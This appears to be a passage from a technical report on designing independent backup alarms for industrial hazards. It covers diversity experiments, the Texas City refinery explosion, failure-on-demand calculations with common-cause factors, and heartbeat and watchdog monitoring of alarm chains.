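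The reply is convincing on that central point. The critics had a stronger argument when they said that students writing a few hundred lines differ from an industrial team, although they too had used students. Another of their objections has little force for alarms. They argued that two programs should count as failing together only if they give similar wrong answers, since a vote can reject answers that disagree. But an alarm either sounds or stays silent, so two alarms that both miss a hazard have given the same wrong answer.

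The best support for the result comes from a larger study led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). It used 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, and again the failures were not independent. Knight co-wrote the paper, so it was not entirely an outside check, but so did John Kelly, one of the critics.

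Diversity made the programs usefully more reliable in both studies, but the gain was much smaller than an engineer who assumed independence would have predicted. Knight and Leveson report that groups of three of their programs, voting together, failed about 40 times in a million cases, compared with 700 for a single program. That is roughly an 18-fold improvement, but independence would have cut the figure to about one in a million. In the NASA study, three programs together failed about 30 times less often than one.

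Testing cannot settle whether failures are independent either, at least for systems that must hardly ever fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need. A joint failure expected once in a billion hours will not show up in any test that a manufacturer has time to run. The assumption therefore rests on judgment, and the evidence from smaller programs counts against it.

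N-version programming used to be rare because writing several versions of a program was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. Extra versions are useful only if they fail on different inputs, and programs written by the same model may well contain the same mistakes.

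Designers of a backup alarm should choose deliberately how it differs from the main monitor. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for shared failure modes and alter the design to remove them, rather than leaving diversity to chance. Two teams who each write a program to interpret the same gauge may mishandle the same difficult case. A float switch can still fail, but because it has no program, it will not fail because a programmer misunderstood the geometry of the tank.

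### Texas City, March 23, 2005

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had the kind of backup preferred in the dependency table. A tall distillation tower had a level transmitter, which sent readings to the control room and sounded an alarm when they passed a limit. It also had a hardwired high-level switch with no connection to the transmitter. During a startup on March 23, 2005, operators overfilled the tower. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes the accident.

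The tower was 170 feet tall, but the transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. The transmitter's alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., when the level reached 7.6 feet. The separate switch should have sounded at 7.9 feet but did not. The night crew kept filling the tower until the transmitter read 99% of its range, or just under 9 feet, when the true level was about 13 feet. They then stopped and left the rest of the startup to the day shift.

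The day shift began adding more liquid at 9:51 a.m. without letting any out, and lit the furnace that heated it. The transmitter's reading then fell while the tower filled. At 11:16 it showed 93%, or 8.65 feet, when the liquid was at 67 feet. By 1:04 p.m. it showed 78%, or 7.9 feet, and the liquid had reached 158 feet. Ten minutes later the liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, forced open the relief valves and flowed to a drum with a vent stack. The drum's own high-level alarm also failed. The operator noticed that it had not sounded and concluded that the trouble was trapped gas. The vapor cloud ignited at 1:20 p.m.

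The CSB investigators found a different physical fault in each instrument. Technicians had not calibrated the transmitter for the density of the liquid at its working temperature. Worn, misaligned parts had jammed the switch. The drum alarm had a damaged float. The tower's sight glasses, which would have let operators see the level directly, were too dirty inside to use. A designer who compared only the parts would have called these four failures independent.

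The transmitter and the sight glasses had maintenance in common. Operators had reported problems with both before the startup, but leaking valves prevented repairs while the unit was running, so the work had to wait for a maintenance shutdown. Workers replaced the valves during the shutdown, but supervisors decided that there was too little time to repair the transmitter and postponed that until afterward. Technicians also needed a clean sight glass to calibrate the transmitter properly.

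On March 22, the day before the explosion, technicians had started checking the critical alarms when a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was about to start up. Most of the alarms went unchecked, but the supervisor signed that the checks were complete. The CSB account shows that this one decision removed the protection of testing from many alarms at once, including alarms designed to be separate from one another, though it does not show that one more hour of testing would have exposed the jammed switch.

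Operators could have found the fault without a formal test. The transmitter read 99%, well past the point at which the separate switch should have sounded, so at least one of them had to be faulty. Nobody noticed the contradiction, so nobody reported the switch or recorded it in the log.

Besides sharing maintenance, the two alarms had limits less than four inches apart, and operators routinely filled the tower past both during startups because the level usually dropped once the pumps were running. The transmitter's alarm did sound, and it stayed on throughout the accident. If the switch had worked, it would also have sounded in the early morning, and operators would have had the same reasons to ignore it. It would have contradicted the transmitter only after the transmitter's reading fell below 78%, about ten minutes before the overflow.

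The CSB table of failed instruments correctly lists the effect of the jammed switch as the loss of an independent warning, but that warning would probably have achieved little. Both alarms were based on the assumption that the level would stay within the bottom 9 feet of the tower, and no level instrument could measure the other 161 feet. A switch halfway up would have sounded more than an hour and a half before the overflow and given the operators new information. The problem persists, since CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists both liquid overflow and learning from past incidents among the safety issues in a 2022 fire.

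### What to separate first

Few sites can afford a backup that shares nothing with the main monitor. No standard ranks the items in the dependency table, so the order below is a judgment. Separations rank higher if they protect against silent and likely failures and cost little relative to their benefit.

1. Separate the sensor, and choose one that works on a different principle. A wrong reading looks like a right one, and no equipment further along the chain can correct it. This is especially urgent if the main sensor also controls the process, because its failure may then cause the hazard as well as hide it.

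2. Separate everything between the sensor and the horn. A direct cable deals with the processor, software, network and clock together, usually for much less than the price of a second computer. Set the backup's limit separately too, at a point that normal work never reaches, so that its alarm always means something new.

3. Separate the maintenance. Test the two alarms on different days, have someone else check each calibration, and do not let one supervisor cancel both tests. A site with no money for equipment should start here. It comes third only because careful testing of two alarms cannot help when both rely on one bad sensor between tests.

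4. Separate the response. If an overflow could kill people and there is little time to act, an automatic shutoff should move up to second place, for the reasons that the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board gave. Where the hazard develops slowly, a horn that a second person can hear may be enough.

5. Separate the power supply. Its loss can certainly silence both alarms, but a designer can make that loss obvious with a lamp that goes out or a relay that drops open and starts a battery horn. Without such a sign, power belongs near the top of the list. A battery is cheap enough that most sites should fit one anyway.

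6. Bring in a second design team last. It is expensive, and the Knight and Leveson experiment suggests that people working separately still make many of the same mistakes. A cheaper step is to write down what both alarms take for granted and ask an experienced operator which of those things have ever been untrue.

A site's own repair records can be a good reason to change this order. For example, if technicians keep finding both alarms dead after power cuts, the power supply should come first.

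## Choosing the arrangement and calculating how often no alarm will sound

Once designers know what the backup will share with the main monitor, they have to decide whether either one can sound the horn alone or both must agree. This choice affects how often a real hazard will go unannounced, and designers can work out the size of the effect with a short calculation.

### Four ways to combine alarms

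Engineers call a complete route from sensor to horn a *channel*. Let *q* be the chance that a channel stays silent when the hazard is present, and *f* the chance that it signals a hazard when there is none. Assume for now that the channels fail independently.

If either of two channels can sound the horn, a real hazard goes unannounced only when both miss it, which has probability *q*². One false signal is enough to cause a false alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is 2*f* − *f*². The *f*² is subtracted because 2*f* counts the cases where both channels signal falsely twice. If both channels must agree, the horn stays silent when either misses the hazard, and a false alarm requires two false signals. If two out of three channels must agree, the horn stays silent when any two miss the hazard. Adding the probabilities for the three possible pairs gives 3*q*², but this counts the case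 where all three miss three times, so the correct probability is 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

The last two columns of the table show what happens when *q* and *f* are both 1%.

| Arrangement | Chance of a missed alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Missed alarms in 10,000 demands | False alarms in 10,000 checks with no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | *q* | *f* | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two | *q*² | 2*f* − *f*² | 1 | 199 |
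| Both of two | 2*q* − *q*² | *f*² | 199 | 1 |
| Two of three | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ | 3*f*² − 2*f*³ | 3 | 3 |

A single alarm is enough where its failure would be obvious, or where people would notice the hazard in time without it. It may also be the sensible choice if the only affordable backup would share nearly everything with the main monitor.

The natural arrangement for a backup alarm is "either of two", in which either device can raise the alarm on its own, because a false alarm usually just sends someone to check the tank, whereas a missed alarm may lead to deaths. This arrangement produces about twice as many false alarms as a single device, and people respond less well to alarms that are often wrong.

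Requiring both channels to agree makes sense only where a false response does more harm than a missed hazard. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a dangerous false response on an American Airlines flight in May 1997. An automatic monitor reset a data link because it received roll rates above 40 degrees a second, which its designers had considered implausible. The rates were real, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover from a series of stalls.

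A two-of-three arrangement suits automatic shutdowns, where a missed hazard and a needless stop can both cause serious losses. Technicians can also take one channel out for testing and leave two in service, but someone must decide beforehand whether a shutdown then requires a signal from one or both. The arrangement needs a third sensor and a vote-counting device on which all three channels depend. A site can also let any one channel sound the horn but require signals from two to close the valve.

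An extra condition can make an either-of-two arrangement much weaker. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and a separate unit measured the fuel levels and could generate its own low-fuel warning. But the aircraft's warning computer disregarded that unit unless both fuel computers had failed. Both had faults, but one was still classed as healthy enough to control the pumps, even though its commands never reached them, so the separate unit was disregarded.

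Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added the condition to prevent false alarms. The investigators recommended letting the separate unit trigger the warning at any time. A backup alarm should be able to sound without evidence that the main monitor has failed, because a silent failure produces no such evidence.

### From a failure rate to a missed alarm

Demands are too rare for most sites to measure *q* directly. They can more easily estimate it from how often alarms of that type break and how often technicians test them.

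In her Norwegian course slides on reliability, *Pålitelighetsnettverk og beregning av PFD og PFH*, Lundteigen (2026) separates dangerous failures, which disable a safety function, from those that do not. She also separates failures that the equipment reports from those that stay hidden. A reported failure may take 12 to 24 hours to repair, but a hidden one can last for months, so the calculation focuses on hidden dangerous failures. Let λ be their rate and *T* the time between *proof tests*, the scheduled tests meant to reveal them.

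At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the alarm has already failed is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is below about 0.1. This chance rises in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λ*T* just before the next, so its average is λ*T*/2. The average is called the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the alarm does not work when it is needed. It is half of λ*T* because the alarm fails during a given interval with probability λ*T*, on average halfway through, and then does not work for the remaining half.

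Two independent alarms both fail in the same interval with probability (λ*T*)². If both fail at random moments, the later failure comes, on average, two-thirds of the way through the interval. No alarm works for the remaining third, so the probability of failure on demand is (λ*T*)²/3. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, reach the same result by integration. They also give λ*T* for an arrangement where both of two alarms must work, and (λ*T*)² where two of three must work. If either of two alarms is enough but they have different failure rates, λ₁ and λ₂, the probability becomes λ₁λ₂*T*²/3.

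Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using FTA* that squaring λ*T*/2 gives too low a figure, (λ*T*)²/4. If technicians test both alarms on the same day, the chance of being dead peaks for both just before the next test, and multiplying the averages does not account for this. Testing them half an interval apart reduces the figure from (λ*T*)²/3 to 5(λ*T*)²/24, a drop of more than a third.

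None of this yet allows for common causes. The usual correction is the *beta factor*, β, the fraction of each alarm's hidden failures that disable both alarms together. The other failures occur independently at a rate of (1 − β)λ. The shared ones behave like the failures of one alarm with a rate of βλ, because having a second alarm does nothing against them. For either of two, the probability of failure on demand is therefore

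((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

Engineers have to estimate β because data sheets don't give it. IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, has them score a design on matters such as separation and diversity, and for sensors the score gives a β between 1% and 10%. This estimate is a structured judgment rather than a measurement, and the best evidence for it is the table of dependencies from the previous section.

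With three channels, a cause that disables only two may be enough to silence the horn. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* adjusts β for this, so the shared-cause term is twice as large when two of three channels are needed to sound the horn as when either of two is enough.

### A worked example

Suppose an alarm has hidden dangerous failures at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and technicians test it yearly, every 8,760 hours. Then λ*T* is 0.0175, and the probability of failure on demand is 8.8 × 10⁻³. About one such alarm in 57 fails each year and stays out of action for six months on average.

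The number of unwarned events per year is the probability of failure on demand multiplied by the demand rate. For example, a company with 500 tanks, each of which reaches its alarm level once in ten years, has 50 demands a year. The table compares five ways such a company could protect its tanks.

| Protection on each tank | Probability of failure on demand | Demands with no alarm | Unwarned events across 500 tanks |
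|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, yearly test | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 114 | One every 2.3 years |
| Two fully independent alarms, yearly tests | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 9,800 | One every 195 years |
| Two alarms with β = 10%, yearly tests | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,040 | One every 21 years |
| One alarm, complete monthly test | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,370 | One every 27 years |
| One alarm, monthly test that misses a tenth of the failure modes for ten years | 9.4 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 106 | One every 2.1 years |

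A company that assumed independence would expect the backup to cut unwarned events 86-fold. If 10% of failures are shared (β = 10%), the backup cuts them ninefold, and shared failures account for 91% of those that remain. However reliable the backup is, it can't cut unwarned events by a factor of much more than 1/β. Adding a third similar alarm would hardly help, but reducing β to 1% would bring the figure down to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

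Testing the single alarm every month does slightly better than adding the second one, and may be cheaper, but only if the test can find every failure. For incomplete tests, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, separate the failures the test reveals from those that stay hidden until an overhaul. Here, the nine-tenths that the monthly test can find contribute 0.7 × 10⁻³. The other tenth can stay hidden for ten years and contributes 8.8 × 10⁻³ however often the test is run, which is as much as the whole alarm did with a complete yearly test.

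HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* shows the same effect with illustrative figures for a shutoff valve. Testing the valve fully every four years gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.032. Moving it partway every three months reduces this to 0.015, but further partial tests could never bring it below 0.014. The example suggests that spending money on a more complete test will often do more good than spending it on a more frequent one. A backup of a different design can also help, since testing may not miss the same kinds of failure in the backup as in the main alarm.

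The designer also has to calculate the probability of failure for the whole chain, which is approximately the sum of the probabilities for its links when those are small. In Lundteigen's case study, three pressure transmitters voting two of three have a probability of failure on demand of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, including shared failures. The logic adds 3.5 × 10⁻³ and the valve and its control parts add 1.1 × 10⁻², for a total of 1.46 × 10⁻². Eliminating every shared failure among the transmitters would reduce the total only to 1.45 × 10⁻². Likewise, two excellent level sensors do little to improve a warning system whose only horn is unreliable.

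Littlewood and Rushby also weigh each kind of error by its cost, which helps decide whether a backup is worthwhile. In the example with a β of 10%, the backup prevents 0.00078 unwarned events per tank per year. If it also causes one false alarm a year, it is worth having when an unwarned event costs more than about 1,300 times as much as a false alarm. That would easily be true of a large gasoline tank near other people's homes or offices, but might not be true of a tank of water.

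### When the formulas hold

The formulas assume a constant failure rate, so they don't apply to new equipment with manufacturing defects or old equipment that is wearing out. They also assume that each proof test finds every hidden failure, that repairs leave the alarm as good as new, and that demands occur at times unrelated to the alarm's condition.

Demands must also be rare. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than 1. If the alarm with yearly tests had a demand every month, simple multiplication would predict 0.105 unwarned events a year, six times the alarm's failure rate. This prediction is too high because the first missed demand would usually reveal the failure. For functions with more than one demand a year, Lundteigen calculates the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

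Repair time can matter more than the formulas suggest. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example of two alarms, each with a hidden failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests and month-long repairs. Hidden independent failures contribute 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to the average probability that neither alarm will work when needed. If technicians disconnect both alarms whenever they repair one, the time without protection adds 1.5 × 10⁻³, more than 50 times as much.

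The failure rate is often the least certain number in the calculation. Lundteigen notes that manufacturers count mainly random failures and hear about problems only while the warranty lasts. Operating records also include failures caused by harsh surroundings, poor maintenance and misuse. One manufacturer gives a rate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for a pressure transmitter, whereas the results in her case study imply about 5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 15 times as high. However, operating data may describe older models and different maintenance. A designer who has only the manufacturer's figure should repeat the calculation with a rate ten times as high and see whether the decision changes.

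A site can rarely settle the question from its own experience. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that an alarm with the failure rate in the worked example will pass about 56 yearly tests before it fails one. Even with 25 such alarms, a site would find a failed one only about every two years.

The formulas fit software least well. The race condition in FirstEnergy's alarm program had been there since the programmers wrote the code, so its presence did not become more likely with each month since the last test, and a proof test would not have removed it. For a complex program, the fraction of demands on which it will fail is a more useful measure.

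### Safety integrity levels and the human response

Process engineers group probabilities of failure on demand into *safety integrity levels*. Level 1 covers probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4, which covers 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100,000. The *risk reduction* is the inverse of the probability, so a safety function that fails on 1 demand in 100 makes accidents 100 times less frequent, provided that it prevents the accident whenever it works.

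In the worked example, the single alarm with a yearly test falls within level 2. Two alarms with a β of 10% just reach level 3, but with a β of 11% they would drop to level 2. Nobody can estimate β that precisely, so a result this close to a boundary should count as the lower level. The level applies to the whole function, from sensor to final action. IEC 61511 also sets requirements for design, minimum redundancy and management, which must be met whatever level the calculation gives.

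Practitioners claim much less risk reduction when a person has to respond. In *layer of protection analysis*, a common method in the process industries, engineers estimate how often something goes wrong and then credit each independent safeguard with reducing the risk. They usually credit an alarm and the operator's response with no more than a tenfold reduction. One reason is that many alarms run through the ordinary control system, and IEC 61511 caps the credit for such a system at a tenfold reduction unless the company has built it to the standard. The other is that people under pressure often respond wrongly or too late, and testing the equipment does not reduce these errors.

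If operators respond wrongly or too late to one alarm in ten, protection with one alarm and a yearly test fails on 10.8% of demands. Adding the backup with a β of 10% cuts the chance that no alarm will sound to a ninth, but the protection still fails on 10.1% of demands. Engineers therefore do not normally count two alarms as two safeguards if both rely on the same operator.

### A simple backup behind a complex monitor

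Two complex monitors may fail on the same hard demands, as the student-written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. If 1% of demands are hard, and each monitor independently misses 10% of those and none of the rest, then each fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or 1 in 10,000, rather than the 1 in a million given by multiplying their overall failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby point out that an assessor would need to know how closely the demands that are hard for one monitor match those that are hard for the other, and that this is very hard to estimate.

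Littlewood and Rushby propose a way around the problem, using the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the assessors required only that it fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hardwired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect" because something so simple might have no design faults.

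Let *a* be the chance that the complex monitor fails on a given demand, and *b* the chance that the simple backup contains a design fault. If the backup has no fault, an alarm always sounds. If it has one, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which the backup fails whenever the complex monitor does. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most *ab*.

Multiplying is valid here because the second number describes the backup's design, not its performance on a particular demand. If an assessor already knows *a*, learning that the backup contains a fault does not make the main monitor any more likely to fail this time. Multiplying by the backup's failure rate instead would not be valid, because both systems might fail on the same hard demands.

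Nobody knows *a* or *b* exactly, and one misunderstanding of the hazard could make both too optimistic. Littlewood and Rushby therefore include a probability *C* that some common fault defeats everything, which gives an upper limit of *C* + (1 − *C*)*ab*. With 10⁻³ for *a*, 10⁻² for *b* and 10⁻⁵ for *C*, the limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If *a* and *b* were each 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just above 10⁻⁵ because of *C*. British practice for civil nuclear plants discourages claiming a probability below 10⁻⁵ for common causes.

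Later work has made the approach more flexible. Littlewood and Rushby report a result that lets assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% sure that *a* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that *b* is, they can be 85% sure that both systems together fail on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a chance of failure so small that it makes no practical difference.

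The reasoning is sound, but the numbers should be used with care. Littlewood and Rushby admit that assessors had no experience of estimating the chance that a design is imperfect, and chose 10⁻² as a cautious value. They also leave out hardware failures, which they consider small and well understood. That may be reasonable for a nuclear protection system but not for a float switch on a tank. If both alarms also have hidden hardware failures at the rate in the worked example, with yearly tests, the total rises from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, even if none of those failures share a cause.

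A backup can also work perfectly but check for the wrong thing. The monitor on the American Airlines flight did what its designers had specified. A working high-level switch at Texas City would have set off its alarm at a level that operators routinely exceeded. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that the backup check a safety condition directly instead of checking whether the main system follows its own specification. On the A340, for example, a monitor could have compared the amount of fuel in each tank and warned the pilots well before the engines ran short.

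Their result is therefore a good reason to choose a simple backup, but a designer should add the backup's hardware failures before quoting 2 × 10⁻⁵ for it. Regardless of the formula, engineers can also examine and test a short chain of parts much more thoroughly than 100,000 lines of code.

### Whether a backup can reduce safety

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that more guards might make the facilities less secure. Adding redundancy can introduce a new fault that defeats the whole system. People may also put in less effort because they expect others to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. An organization that feels safer may take more risks, which he calls overcompensation.

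All three could apply to alarms. A badly designed backup might short-circuit the power supply it shares with the main monitor. Because there is a second alarm, technicians might postpone a test, and operators might fill tanks closer to the limit.

The evidence for Sagan's argument is mostly theoretical. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common faults. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a mathematical model in which each new team member reduces everyone's effort, so a larger team can be less reliable. These models show that the argument is consistent, but not how often the harms of redundancy outweigh its benefits in real plants.

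Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds other ways a larger guard force could do harm, and cites some evidence from interviews that these had happened at US nuclear plants. But he notes that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring no substantial benefit.

The worked example gives a rough estimate of how much shirking or overcompensation would cancel the benefit of a backup alarm. With a β of 10%, two alarms would become worse than one tested yearly only if technicians stretched the interval between tests from one year to about six. If technicians kept testing every year but operators took more risks, demands would have to become nine times as frequent to cancel the benefit. Changes that large are possible at a badly run site, but somebody should notice them.

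The margin is much smaller if safety depends on an operator's response. In the earlier calculation, the backup reduced the share of demands on which protection failed from 10.8% to 10.1%. That benefit would disappear if operators failed to respond properly to 10.7% of alarms instead of 10% because they felt safer, and no site could detect a change that small. Sagan's argument is therefore a strong objection to a second horn for the same operator but a weak one to a backup that shuts a valve.

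A simple, separate backup is also less likely to introduce a new common fault, because it has few connections through which it could disable the main monitor. It does not stop people from becoming less careful, so a site that installs one should keep the old test interval for both alarms. The site should record that decision when it approves the backup, so that nobody can later cite the second alarm as a reason to test the first less often.

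## Making the alarm system report its own failure

With a yearly proof test, a dead alarm goes unnoticed for six months on average. A continuous check can shorten that to minutes, but only for the failures it can detect, so the share of failures it detects usually matters more than its speed. The single alarm in the worked example had a probability of failure on demand of 8.8 × 10⁻³. If a check reported every failure immediately and repairs took 24 hours, the figure would fall to 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. If the check missed one failure in ten, and those failures went unnoticed until the yearly test, the figure would be 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 19 times as high.

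### What each check can detect

The simplest check is a *fail-safe circuit*, in which current normally flows and holds a relay in position. When liquid lifts the float switch in a tank, the switch opens, the current stops, and the relay springs back and starts a battery-powered horn. A cut cable, a loose terminal or a power cut also stops the current and starts the horn. The circuit cannot detect a stuck float, a short circuit that carries current past the open switch, or a flat battery in the horn. Every power cut also causes a false alarm.

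Many fire panels detect broken wires by passing a small current through a resistor at the far end of the cable. If the current stops, the panel shows a fault. If a detector operates, it lets a larger current through and the panel sounds the alarm.

A device can also run a *self-test*, for example by checking its memory or feeding a known voltage into the circuit that reads the sensor. This finds failed electronics between the times the device is needed. It seldom finds faults outside the device, such as a blocked pipe leading to a pressure sensor, and a faulty processor may produce a wrong test result. The test covers only what its author thought to include. FirstEnergy's restart diagnostics passed in 2003 because they checked whether programs were running, not whether the system was producing alarms.

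A *watchdog timer* is a separate counter that runs down unless the program keeps resetting it. If the counter reaches zero, the timer restarts the program or raises a monitor-failure alert. A stall like FirstEnergy's will run the counter down if the program resets it only after working through the latest batch of events. If a background routine resets it every second instead, the counter may never run out, even while the alarm program is stuck in a loop. A watchdog timer cannot detect wrong answers that arrive on time. Somebody also needs to read a log of the automatic restarts, because a program that crashes 50 times a day may miss a hazard during a restart.

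A watchdog timer usually sits next to the program it monitors, so a power cut can stop both. A heartbeat is a regular message to another machine, which detects when the messages stop, so it can also reveal a power failure or a broken connection between the two. But it proves only that the part sending it is working. FirstEnergy's main server ran for 27 minutes after its alarm program stalled, and a simple "still here" message from the server would have kept arriving. Each heartbeat should also carry a new number or time, so that the receiver can detect when a faulty machine along the way resends an old one.

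### Old readings and disagreeing sensors

A *stale-value check* flags any reading older than a set limit. The sensor has to supply the time stamp, because a computer that stamps readings as it forwards them makes old ones look new. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots and similar machines dependable, recommends setting explicit limits on the age of data and restricting what the machine may do when data are older than that.

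An age limit does not catch a stuck sensor. Most real measurements flicker in the last digit, so a program can flag a reading that has not changed for, say, ten minutes. This works badly with instruments that round coarsely, and the level in an idle tank may really be constant. A level that does not rise while the inlet pump is running is a better sign of a fault in the gauge, the pump or the pipework.

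Values that a computer calculates need an age limit too. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the loss of Air France flight 447 between Rio de Janeiro and Paris, gives an example from air traffic control. Controllers in Dakar were due to take over the flight partway across the Atlantic. They had no radio or data contact with it, but they had entered its flight plan, and their computer generated a virtual flight along the planned route. The airplane hit the sea at 2:14 a.m. At 2:47 the Dakar controller told his colleague in Cape Verde that he estimated it would leave Dakar's airspace at 3:45. A minute later he added that the crew had not yet been in touch.

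*Sensor comparison* can expose a sensor whose readings are fresh, changing and plausible but wrong. With two sensors, a large difference shows that at least one has failed but not which. A designer must choose how large the difference has to be and how long it must last before it triggers an alarm, because a tight limit causes false alarms and a loose one lets a slow error grow. Averaging a right reading with a wrong one gives a wrong result, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against automatically averaging sensors that disagree. It says that disagreement should lead to a fallback or to a way of combining the readings that takes the risk into account.

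Two sensors that share a cause of failure can fail together and still agree. A check on how fast a reading changes can catch some of these cases. Ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes on Air France 447. One set of computers detected that the measured speeds differed, and another detected that several had dropped suddenly. According to the BEA, engineers designed the second check specifically to detect the blockage of several probes at once. Both checks worked, but the crew saw only the consequences, such as the autopilot disconnecting. No message showed that the computers had rejected the airspeeds.

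### A heartbeat through the whole chain

A site could run all of these checks and still have no working alarm, because each check covers one part of the chain and a fault may lie between those parts. The remedy is to send the heartbeat along the route a real alarm would take. Users of Prometheus, a free program that collects measurements from computers and raises alerts, have a standard way to do this.

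PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* describes the design. Prometheus repeatedly checks a list of rules, each of which raises an alert when a condition, such as a disk being nearly full, is true. The administrator adds a rule whose condition is the number 1, so its alert is always on. Alertmanager, the companion program that sends out notifications, forwards this alert every few minutes to a service outside the organization. That service notifies a person if the alert does not arrive within the usual interval plus some slack.

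The alert is usually called "Watchdog", but in this report's terms it is a heartbeat. If Prometheus stops evaluating rules, Alertmanager crashes or the organization loses its internet connection, the messages stop. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, a guide for people responding when the alert disappears, also lists bad credentials, a wrong destination address and firewalls as likely causes. Any break in the route stops the messages, so nobody has to foresee the particular fault.

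An outside service has to check for the alarm system's heartbeat, because a program that has stopped cannot report that its own heartbeat is missing. The service also needs its own way to reach people. If it sends email through the organization's mail server, a network failure will stop both the heartbeat and the alert that it is missing.

It is easy to set up an always-on alert without an outside service to detect when it stops. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts*, documentation for a database product, describes a Watchdog alert that the product sends to a "null receiver", which discards it, to avoid unnecessary noise. Unless the customer changes that setting, nobody is notified if the alert stops, although an administrator who looks may notice that it is gone.

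The complete design still misses some failures. The always-on rule uses no measurements, so it will keep raising its alert even if every sensor stops reporting. Administrators need separate rules that raise an alert when expected measurements are missing. The heartbeat also doesn't show that the other rules are correct. If someone mistypes the name of a measurement in the disk rule, that rule will never raise an alert, but the heartbeat will continue.

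The heartbeat and the alarms may also differ in the last step of their routes. Ironflow's *Alerts & Monitoring Scenarios*, the manual for a small software product, describes sending the heartbeat to an outside service, Healthchecks.io, and other notifications to the chat program Slack. It lists several reasons Slack messages may stop, including an expired address and a renamed or archived channel. In either case, the heartbeat would continue but nobody would receive the alarms. Where the routes have to differ, the alarm system should report failed deliveries by a second route, and a scheduled test should check for failures it doesn't report.

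### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Suppose the alarm system sends a beat every 60 seconds and the outside service raises an alert after three misses. The third miss comes 180 seconds after the failure if the system fails just after sending a beat, or about 120 seconds after if it fails just before one is due. People learn of the failure in two to three minutes, plus any extra time allowed for late beats and the time the message takes to reach them.

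Waiting for three misses in a row prevents most false monitor-failure alerts. If the network loses 1% of beats at random, an alert after every miss would go off about 14 times a day, while three misses in a row would happen only about once in two years. Networks tend to lose several messages together, though, so operators should check their own site's record of lost beats before choosing the number.

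People can get used to missed heartbeats. The crew of Air France 447 should have reported their position at about 2:20 a.m., but the first official alert message did not go out until 8:22. BEA explains that radio contact often failed in that area, so controllers treated the silence as normal. A heartbeat sent over an unreliable connection has the same weakness, and improving the connection will help more than telling staff to take each missed heartbeat seriously.

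A three-minute delay in detecting a failed alarm usually does little harm, because an unrelated hazard is unlikely to arise in that time. The delay matters when the same event causes the hazard and disables the alarm, as a fire in a cable duct can, or when the hazard is already growing when the alarm fails. Suppose a tank takes 15 minutes to fill from its alarm level to the brim, and stopping the delivery takes 10. If the alarm fails as the liquid reaches the alarm level, people have five minutes to learn of the failure. A three-minute heartbeat is fast enough, provided someone then checks the tank at once.

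Default settings may be too slow. Alertdog, a program that waits for the Prometheus heartbeat, checks every two minutes and raises an alarm after five minutes of silence, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. With those settings, up to seven minutes could pass between the last beat and the alarm. That would have been fast enough for FirstEnergy, whose operators had about 50 minutes between the stall and the loss of their first major line, but it is too slow for the tank.

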